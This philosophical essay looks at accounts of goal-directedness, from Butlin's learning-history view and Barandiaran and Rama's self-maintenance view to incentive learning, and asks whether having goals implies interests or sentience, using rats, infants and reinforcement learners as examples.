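Philosophers who want to deny that glaciers have goals often look for standards by which an activity can succeed or fail. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that a glacier has no such standards. Natural selection has given the heart the function of pumping blood, so its activity can succeed or fail, but a heart still isn't an agent with a goal.

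For Butlin, a system has a goal if it has learned to act in certain ways because of what those actions contribute to success over a series of interactions. A rat gets nothing for running from the start of a maze to the junction, but it learns to do so because the junction leads to a pellet. A program that learns to play video games by reinforcement learning qualifies for the same reason. A program that learns to label photographs does not, because its training corrects each label separately and its answers have no effect on which photograph comes next.

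This account depends on the system's history. If a mouse turns right because doing so used to bring it closer to cheese, it has a goal, but if it turns right because of an injury, it does not. A program that has only learned to copy a skilled game-player's moves is not an agent, even if it plays identically. If history matters in this way, we cannot tell whether the mouse has a goal from its present behaviour or brain activity without some evidence of how they came about.

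The account also differs from animal psychology in what it counts as having a goal. Butlin says that it is not meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, and a learned habit can have a goal in this sense even if it persists after its outcome is devalued. Learners that only choose between levers with different payoffs are not generally agents on this account, because pressing a lever does not change the situation they face next. That would exclude the learner in the two-lever example that Amir and colleagues use to illustrate their theory.

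*Rethinking Biological Functions* objects to theories that base a trait's function on natural selection, because they imply that a new trait that helps a bacterium survive has no function until selection has acted on it for generations. It instead explains a trait's function by the trait's contribution to a goal. That may work for functions, but anyone who accepts it can't then use functions to explain what goals are.

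Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in how an organism currently maintains itself. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on this pumping and sustains the heart in turn. They argue that behaviour has a similar organisation. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens it, but goals arise only within a network of habits that support one another and that the animal has to keep in working order.

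They set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The animal must:

- start an action in relation to a goal;
- adjust the action, or try another, when something gets in the way;
- end it in a way that makes sense, for example by stopping after success or by giving up.

A mouse that finds another way round when the experimenter blocks its path, and stops searching once it has eaten the cheese, seems to meet all three requirements. A mouse that keeps pushing against the barrier on its right fails the second. These requirements, like an animal psychologist's interventions, concern how behaviour responds to change.

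The account also allows for mistakes. In a well-known test, infants repeatedly find a toy in one place, watch someone hide it in another, and still reach for the first. Their behaviour resembles that of the mouse that still turns right when the cheese has moved. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infants have a goal, but that their goals and habits are poorly coordinated. Measuring only success would not distinguish pursuing a goal badly from having none.

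Neither natural selection nor self-maintenance settles how specifically to describe an animal's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which what a mental state is about depends at least partly on biological function. But when a mouse's ancestors found food, they obtained a particular piece, food of a certain kind and relief from hunger at once, so natural selection could have favoured an interest in any of these. Self-maintenance may be a reason to choose relief from hunger, which keeps the mouse alive, but animals also seek saccharin, which provides no energy.

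These accounts may not all describe the same thing. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) argues that actions done without awareness of any reason need a different explanation from actions done because the agent is aware of a reason. A history of selection or learning could explain the first kind, while beliefs and desires explain the second.

### From goals to beliefs, desires and feelings

Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in 1990 that experiments can show whether a rat acts on beliefs and desires. In their view, contingency degradation provides evidence of the belief, and devaluation of the desire. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Heyes and Dickinson later maintained that only strictly controlled laboratory experiments can test whether an animal acts intentionally, so an animal that approaches food is not necessarily doing so.

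One objection is that a simple model-based planning program can pass both tests. Either the program has beliefs and desires in the same sense as the rat, or passing the tests is not enough to show that a system has them.

Butlin's work supports something close to the first answer. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that learners which use a model to look ahead can do what one may reasonably call acting for reasons. This claim is about how a system chooses its actions, so a program could act for reasons in this sense without feeling anything.

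Dickinson and Balleine have proposed that feeling helps link bodily needs to goals. They start from incentive learning, in which a rat must taste a food while hungry before hunger raises the food's value. They suggest that hunger changes how pleasant the food is, and that the rat learns the food's value from this pleasure. Feeling would then carry information about bodily needs to the part of the mind that plans actions, which cannot detect those needs directly.

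People sometimes seem to have a need without the matching goal. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes children who become grumpy after missing a meal but don't realise they want food until they take a bite.

The proposal explains why a rat that can plan would still have to taste its food again. But the taste could change the stored value without any feeling, since the taste-based estimates in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations work just as well if nothing about the food is pleasant. Incentive learning shows that eating gives the rat information it lacked, but it doesn't show whether that information comes as a feeling, because the rat would press the lever the same amount either way.

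Feeling also cannot be the only way the body affects behaviour. In the two-action experiment, the last action before sucrose declined without a second tasting. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to an automatic process, so the result is compatible with the proposal that goals depend on feeling. But it means that a change in an animal's behaviour after its needs change is weak evidence that the animal has felt anything.

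### From goals to interests

Showing that an animal or a program has a goal does not establish that failure is bad for it, or that it therefore has interests which others should consider. A thing can fail by a standard of success without being harmed. A heart that pumps poorly fails at its function, but the harm is to the animal. A defender could reply that a goal, unlike the heart's function, belongs to the whole system. That identifies what has failed, but it does not show that failing makes the system worse off.

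The self-maintenance account gives a stronger basis for saying that things can go badly for an organism, since the organism may stop existing. But so may a plant in a drought, so someone who thinks that only creatures with feelings have interests will want further evidence.

Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, approaches the question through sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience is arguably sufficient for an individual to matter morally, and may be necessary. Butlin starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided, and asks what it takes to represent things this way. Sentience also requires consciousness, so a learner could have a goal, in that it treats an outcome as something to obtain, without being sentient.

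### What "experience" means in the formal theory

The vocabulary of telic-state theory can make the theory seem to offer this further evidence. Amir and colleagues say they prefer the word "experience" to "trajectory" or "history" to emphasise what an agent experiences. They describe streams of experience as subjective, and support dividing experience into separate steps by citing research which suggests that conscious perception is also discrete.

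None of this affects the mathematics. By the theory's definition, even a thermostat can have an experience, such as "18 degrees, heating on, 19 degrees, heating on". The simulated rats that chose wells at random had the same kind of experiences as the real rats. Replacing "experience" with "history" throughout the theory would not change the definition of a telic state, the telic distance or the learning rule. A rat's telic states would also be the same whether or not it enjoyed its pellets, as long as it ranked experience distributions in the same order.
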